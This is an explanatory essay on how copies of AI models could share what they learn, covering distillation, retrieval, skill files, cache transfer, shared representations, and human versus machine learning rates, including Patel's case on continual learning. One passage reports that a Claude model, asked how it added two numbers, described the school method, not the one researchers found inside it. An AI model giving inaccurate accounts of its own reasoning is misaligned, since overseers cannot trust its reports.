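Engineers can also distil several adapters into one student model. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) did this with four adapters for an image generator, each trained to improve a different quality, such as the legibility of written words. The student scored higher than the original generator on all six measures, but individual adapters still scored higher than the student on several of the measures they were trained to improve.

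A simpler solution is to use the adapters in turn and pass the result between them as text. With the pump adapter attached, the model lists the parts needed to fix a worn bearing. A program then swaps in the port adapter, and the model reads the list and works out the charge.

### Putting it in writing

Text can also replace the adapters. If the company puts the pump manual in a shared folder, every copy can use it immediately without further training, and so can models from other developers. If the folder is too large to read for every question, a search program retrieves the passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input.

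Models often use facts from their input more flexibly than facts from their weights. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" could not infer "B is A", but noted that models can do this when the statement is in the prompt. Text also makes it easiest to choose what to share, since anyone can read the file and delete the telephone numbers first. It adds knowledge without changing the weights, though a long input can distract a model from the relevant passage.

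The main recurring cost is reading, although reading a token takes only about a third as much computing as training on it. If B needs 24 examples of 50 tokens for each of the manual's 10,000 facts, it has to train on 12 million tokens, which takes as much computing as reading the 150,000-token manual 240 times. So if B reads the whole manual for every question, training becomes cheaper after 240 questions. If a search program supplies only 1,500 tokens each time, it takes 24,000 questions. (This ignores the cost of writing the examples, which favours text further, and the fact that long inputs need extra computing, which favours training.)

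Developers also write down procedures for models to follow. In 2025, Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with small programs, for tasks such as filling in a form. The model at first reads only a short description of each skill and opens the rest when a task requires it, so it has less text to read.

*SkillsBench* (2026) found that such files, when prepared by people, raised AI agents' average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in health care, but the files lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks. Files that the models wrote themselves before attempting a task gave no benefit on average.

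Models do better if they write their notes after trying a task. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), a model kept a growing set of notes on what had worked and what had failed, which improved results on agent tasks by 10.6%. Other copies of the model could read the same notes immediately. Of the methods described here, this comes closest to letting a chatbot in Seoul learn something at noon and a copy in Toronto use it a minute later.

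Text can't easily convey a skill that nobody can describe. The Claude model that added 36 and 59 partly by a rough rule is a small example. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, rather than the method they had found inside it. A file written by that model would teach a procedure the model doesn't use. The robots that learned to pack a box from thousands of attempts would have a bigger version of this problem, because much of what they learned is small movements that are hard to put into words. Text can therefore convey all the facts in a manual, but often only part of what a model has learned by practice.

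### Sending activations instead of words

When one model writes a message to another, it reduces its activations to a series of tokens, and the second model has to compute new activations from them. Engineers can skip this conversion by sending the activations directly.

Models usually share knowledge without combining their weights by sharing a cache. As a language model reads, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at every layer, so it can use earlier tokens without processing them again. If one copy reads the pump manual and saves this cache, an identical copy can load it and continue as if it had read the manual itself. The transfer is exact, and the second copy doesn't have to process the manual.

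But the files are large. For Qwen3-8B, the cache takes up about 147 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number, so a chapter of 10,000 tokens needs about 1.5 gigabytes, while the chapter's text takes up about 40 kilobytes. The second copy could have produced the cache from the text, so sending the cache saves computing but adds no knowledge. The same is true of the gradients that copies exchange in training.

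Different models need a translator to share their caches. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one language model's cache into a form that another could use. Both models read the same question, and the network blended the first model's cache into the second's without changing either model's weights. The second model then answered more accurately than either did alone. It was also about 3–5% more accurate and about twice as fast as when the first model sent it a written message.

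This shows that two models can exchange useful information without a common language, which Wolfram had doubted. But the engineers had to train the translator, and they need a separate one for each direction between each pair of models, so ten models would need 90. More importantly, the receiver gets only what the sender has computed about the current question, and loses it when the conversation ends. If copy A's cache helps B with a question about the seal, B will need A again for the next question. The transfer is additive, and efficient once a translator exists, but complete only for one input at a time. It is also hard to establish that the transfer is selective, because nobody can read a cache to check what else is in it.

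### Do different models represent things in the same way?

Translators would be easy to build if all good models arranged their knowledge alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models become more alike in this way as they improve, because they all learn from data about the same world.

To test whether image and language networks represent things similarly, researchers took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others whose activations in an image network were most similar. They did the same for the captions in a language model and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image networks, but the best score was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and chance gives about 0.01. The researchers left open whether the remaining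 gap was noise or a real difference.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues reported stronger evidence in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Some networks turn a piece of text into a single list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers trained a translator to convert one such network's lists into another's, without showing it which lists came from the same text. Its translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct lists, where 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. This would be impossible if the two networks had arranged meanings in unrelated ways.

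*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) later narrowed the claim. It found that some common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get larger. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent agreement in overall structure, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

This is roughly what Yudkowsky's two AIs would need to match up their ideas of an apple. If both place apples near pears and far from pumps, someone can work out which pattern in one corresponds to which pattern in the other. But finer details can still differ. Blank and colleagues took the directions that stood for ten animals and emotions in a Qwen model and in OLMo, a model from another developer. A direction usually helped predict what its own model had written under the influence of that animal or emotion. OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists and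 had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary sentences.

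## Does sharing make AI systems learn faster than people?

Some of the ways to get the pump manual from copy A to copy B take only seconds. But a machine can receive a lesson quickly and still be a slow learner, so a comparison with people has to keep four things apart:

- how much experience one learner needs to master something
- how much experience all the learners together gather in a day
- how long a finished lesson takes to reach the others
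- how long it takes to combine many different lessons in one learner

Hinton's comparison of a trillion bits with 100 bits per sentence is about how fast learners can pass on what they have learned. Machines do this much faster than people, but they need much more experience to learn.

### One skill for 10,000 learners

Suppose a skill takes 1,000 hours of practice to learn, and 10,000 other people need it. If good teaching cuts the time to 300 hours per person, they spend 3 million hours in total. If a machine learns the skill in 1,000 hours, engineers can copy its file to 10,000 other machines in minutes.

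This assumes that the machine needs no more practice than a person. If it needs k times as much, and N others need the skill, the totals are

people: 1,000 + 300 × N hours

machines: 1,000 × k hours

With 10,000 others, the machines spend fewer hours than the people as long as k is below about 3,000. With only ten others, the people spend 4,000 hours in total, and the machines spend fewer only if k is below 4. Copying can therefore make up for very slow learning when thousands of learners need exactly the same skill, but not when the skill is useful in only one workshop.

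Total hours also differ from calendar time. If the machine needs a million hours of practice, a thousand copies that pool what they learn could gather them in about six weeks, as long as that many copies are still useful at once. People can work in parallel too. If everyone who has the skill teaches a class of 30, three rounds of teaching are enough for all 10,000 pupils. That takes 900 hours, less than half a year of full-time work, though the pupils' hours still add up to 3 million.

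Now suppose 100 copies each spend 1,000 hours learning a different skill. Loading one copy's file into the others would give them that skill but erase the ones they had learned, so the engineers have to combine the skills instead. If passing each skill to a common student takes 100 hours of training, the student needs 10,000 hours, ten times as long as the copies took to learn them. If it takes one hour per skill, the student needs only 100 hours. Some skills may also be damaged in the process, as often happens in merging, and someone then has to find and repair them.

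One person would need 30,000 hours of teaching to learn all hundred skills, or about 15 years of full-time work. So machines could combine skills quite inefficiently and still be faster than one person learning them all.

### How much experience do people and models need?

Children learn to talk from relatively little language. They encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. By college age, the average person has encountered about 350 million words, according to an estimate in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026).

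The larger version of *DeepSeek-V4* trained on 33 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, or 70,000 times as many as the college student has encountered. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training text into years of human experience by assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would take 2.3 million years to hear DeepSeek's training text. Other current models use similar amounts. *CypherTurn* (2026) lists 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5 and 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2.

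The ratio of 70,000 is a poor measure of how slowly models learn, because no student knows as many languages, programming libraries and legal systems as these models do. A fairer comparison would use something children also master, such as grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that two small models scored 74% and 81% on a grammar test where guessing gives about 50%. They had trained on about 300 billion tokens, a thousand to ten thousand times as much language as a child encounters by the age of 13. The paper treats this comparison only as an illustration, since children hear speech addressed to them, see what it refers to and can reply, while the models read text that adults wrote for each other.

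Researchers can remove part of that difference by training models on what children hear. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of videos from the daily lives of children aged 6 to 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably as the transcripts got longer. Their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than in models trained on synthetic text, perhaps because children learn much of this by looking and touching, which transcripts leave out.

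Children also get better at learning, as Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, showed with vocabulary records for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age raised to a power κ:

odds ∝ age^κ

If children simply accumulated experience at a steady rate, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The values of κ estimated from the records were between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550, so a typical child with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saying a word at 12 months has about a 60% chance of saying it at 24 months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

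Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed around 1, meaning that each additional word of training helped about as much, in proportion, as the words before it.

He suggests that children accelerate because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. He can't tell from his data which matters more. The data also come from parents' reports of what their children say, so part of the increase may reflect children talking more. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. A large language model can use a new word after a single explanation in its prompt, but only after training on vastly more language than a child encounters.

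Even a ratio of 70,000 does not necessarily make machines slower overall. By the formula above, copying would save hours once about 230,000 learners needed the same result, and popular chatbots have far more users than that. The ratio is a much bigger handicap when a model has to learn something for only one employer.

### What do bits per second measure?

People also seem slow because they can tell each other so little at a time. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found that speakers of all 17 languages they studied convey about 39 bits per second. Ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud, and the researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable. A syllable carries more information if it is harder to guess from the one before. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates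 across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), Spanish speakers produce many predictable syllables and Vietnamese speakers produce fewer, less predictable ones, so both convey information at about the same rate.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a lower figure of about 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general. For example, an expert typist types two words per second at five characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The same method gives 13 bits per second for listening to a clear lecture. Coupé and colleagues' figure of 39 is higher, probably in large part because they measured how well one syllable predicts the next, while a listener can use the whole conversation to guess what comes next.

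The typist's rate counts only choices that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. Our senses take in about a billion bits per second, but almost none of it affects what we do. Memorizing is no faster than typing. The record holder in one memory sport memorized 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

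Weight traffic is a different kind of number, because it measures the size of the file and not how much the receiver learns. A brain would look just as impressive by that standard. Zheng and Meister estimate that it would take up to 50 terabytes to record the strength of every connection in a human brain, although someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. (This assumes that the rest of what the senses take in leaves almost no lasting trace, which they argue for but can't prove.)

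The pump manual's 150,000 tokens are about 600,000 characters, or 600,000 bits at 1 bit per character. Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits per second, so a mechanic could read the manual in four to six hours. Sending A's weights over the single link takes 160 seconds, which is only about a hundred times as fast, even though the link carries about three billion times as many bits per second as the reader takes in.

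That factor of a hundred is rough. The human figure is too low because the mechanic won't remember everything after one reading, but the 160 seconds also exclude the time Copy A spent training on many versions of the manual before it had anything to send.

### How long does a lesson take to reach everyone in 2026?

Since the weights of ordinary chatbots stay fixed in use, a technician who tells one that a certain seal fails in salt water does not teach its other copies anything. Other users get the lesson through the weights only after the developer has trained and released another version. The gap between the end of a model's training data and its release gives a rough idea of the delay:

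| Model | Knowledge or training data ends | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | April 2026 | 4 months |

The dates for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, its developer. The cut-offs for OpenAI's two models come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a secondary source. The gap is even shorter for some newer models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the cut-off for Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize, which runs a set of reasoning tests, published results for that model on 24 July.

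A lesson may take more than one release to reach a model, however. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude Opus 4.6 has the same training data cut-off as Opus 4.5, August 2025. If the technician discovered the problem with the seal in September 2025, neither model could have learned it from that data. Opus 4.7, with data up to January 2026, could have learned it, but only if Anthropic had trained it on the conversation or a published account. Even then, a single mention might not have been enough for the model to learn it.

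*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that leading developers now release new flagship models every few months. The technology allows much faster updates. The fleet of 96 robots improved within a working day, and copies that share written notes can use a new lesson at once. But the developer of a general chatbot has to decide which of its users' claims are true, train the model on them without damaging its other abilities, and test the result, and each of these steps takes longer than sending out the new weights.

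### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning after training without losing what it knew. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the lack of it is the main thing holding AI back. He gives his reasons in "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025).

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, for example by rewriting transcripts or picking clips. He rated them "5/10" at these tasks. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked with his audience and improved. A model would sometimes start to match his taste after they had written four paragraphs together, but lose all of that progress when the session ended.

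Written instructions did not solve this for him. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing the next one notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes. Automatic summaries have the same weakness. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo an improvement he and the tool had worked out because the summary had left out the reason for it.

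He also expects models to become far more valuable once they can learn on the job. Unlike people, who learn separately, copies of an AI working in different jobs could "amalgamate their learnings", so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Such a system might become superintelligent even if its algorithms didn't improve any further. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does.

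A co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied in the comments that they agreed about most things but expected this by the end of 2028. In the scenario, developers start with the crude solution of fine-tuning the model on recent experience from its work, first every week and later every day, until they find something better. The co-author expects AI systems that are very good at programming to speed up the research that leads there.

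Patel also doubted that reinforcement learning would help, because he thought it was not a "deliberate, adaptive process" like human learning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he sees these as differences of degree that are getting smaller. He also expects developers to work around these weaknesses for many purposes by having a model learn something once, at great expense, and then deploying many copies of it.

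Greenblatt was more cautious about how fast progress would be afterwards. If learning from few examples needs a lot of computing, copies that learn on the job may not improve very quickly. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, equal to more than 3,000 lifetimes. At that scale, a method that matched people's efficiency with both data and computing would be enormously powerful almost immediately. He concluded that matching people's efficiency with data must take longer or require more computing than a brain uses.

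*Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* replies more bluntly that the limits Patel describes exist only for people who don't make full use of the tools. Better notes and instructions would probably have helped Patel, but they would not have changed the model's weights, and he had complained that the notes leave out what he can't put into words.

Greenblatt had pointed out that models often failed at programming for reasons unrelated to learning on the job. Models have since become very good at tasks done through a computer's command line, without continual learning. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists several with reported scores near 90% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of such tasks, as of October 2026. But the test gives every model the same fixed tasks, while Patel was concerned with preferences and habits that exist in only one workplace.

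He returned to this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist had described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that the biologist does a hundred such things a day, many of them specific to how her laboratory prepares its slides, and nobody will build a training procedure for each. In the formula, N is tiny for these skills, so copying saves little and the speed of learning depends mostly on the learner's own efficiency.

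### A company run by copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel describes what copies could do once they learn on the job. He imagines a central AI called "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai. It sends out specialised copies of itself to write code, talk to customers and negotiate, and then absorbs what they learn. A human chief executive, by contrast, gets only filtered reports of such work. Patel says he is about 25% sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

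Patel expects the central AI to absorb its copies' knowledge perfectly, and mentions written summaries, shared activations and "surgical modification of the weights" as ways to do it. The experiments give little support for perfect transfer. Summaries lose detail, as his own experience with Claude Code shows. Shared activations last only as long as the receiver keeps them, and engineers have to state a fact in words before they can edit it into a model.

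By December 2025 he preferred a suggestion by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, that agents would bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches. This is much closer to what developers already do. DeepSeek, for example, distils more than ten specialist models into one student. But DeepSeek trained those specialists itself, on subjects it had chosen, and combined them once. The hive mind would have to absorb lessons from thousands of workplaces repeatedly, without one customer's habits making it work less well for another.

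Patel still does not expect a sudden breakthrough. As in June, he predicts that developers will first release versions that only partly work, and he thinks human-level learning may take another five to ten years. *DeepSeek-V4*, published in 2026, still describes online learning, in which a model learns continuously from new experience, as something for the future.

### People share too

The worked comparison was unfair to people in one respect, because it made everyone learn every skill. A hospital needs surgeons and accountants, but its surgeons don't need to know accounting. It would take 10,000 people 300 million hours in total to learn all 100 skills each, but only 3 million if they divided the skills among themselves and each learned one.

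Books help in a similar way. An author writes down a method once, and any number of readers can use it centuries later, although each still has to spend time studying it. Language models benefit from writing more than any human reader, since most of their knowledge comes from text that people wrote.

Machines can divide labour as well. The engineers could keep the 100 specialist files separate and send each question to the right one, instead of combining them. The system would resemble a human organisation, but it could add specialists faster. For problems that need two skills at once, the specialists would have to exchange messages. Combining the skills in one model would be most valuable for these problems, but distillation worked least well on them.

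### Copies that make the same mistakes

Patel supports his idea of automated firms by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that a society's ability to innovate depends on how freely ideas move through a large population of minds. An automated firm could have millions of AI copies. But the argument only works if different minds come up with different ideas, and copies with the same training have much more in common than human colleagues do.

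Suppose five advisers vote on a question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than asking one adviser. Copies of one model fall between these cases, because they choose their words partly at random and may be given different information. How often they share errors depends on the task. One copy may make an arithmetic mistake that another doesn't, but if copy A learned the wrong seal for the pump, every copy of A will recommend it.

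Fast sharing spreads errors and corrections as quickly as knowledge. A developer can fix 10,000 copies at once, which nobody can do with 10,000 mechanics who all learned the wrong method. But someone has to notice the error first, and that is harder when all the copies give the same answer.

*Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, a blog post written in response to one of Hinton's talks, suggests that slow human learning is useful because people build up their understanding over years from different experiences, so they develop different intuitions and try different solutions. The post gives little evidence that slowness itself helps. Developers could also create variety by training models on different data or from different starting weights. Models that differ more are better at catching each other's errors but harder to merge.

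### Learning that has to wait for the world

More copies shorten only the part of learning that they can do at the same time:

time needed = steps that must follow one another + all other practice ÷ number of copies

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 hours consist of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. Learning then takes 100 + 900 ÷ 100 = 109 hours with 100 copies and 100.9 hours with 1,000. It can't take less than 100 hours, however many copies there are.

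Patel gives the example of a model learning to do office work on a computer, which may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly. He expected this to slow training down as tasks got longer. Many copies can attempt the task at the same time, but none gets a result until the two hours are over.

Firms face much longer delays. Even in Patel's account of a company run by AI, the firm's internal planning needs a slower outside check, which profits and losses provide in a market economy. Simulations can replace some of the waiting when people already understand the process well, as in a game with fixed rules, but simulated customers may not buy what real customers would.

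The same holds for the pump. If a new kind of seal takes six months to show whether it leaks, a thousand copies with a thousand pumps can test a thousand seals in that time. They then need another six months to test a design based on the results. A mechanic with one pump would wait just as long for each test, but would have tried only two seals by the end of the year.
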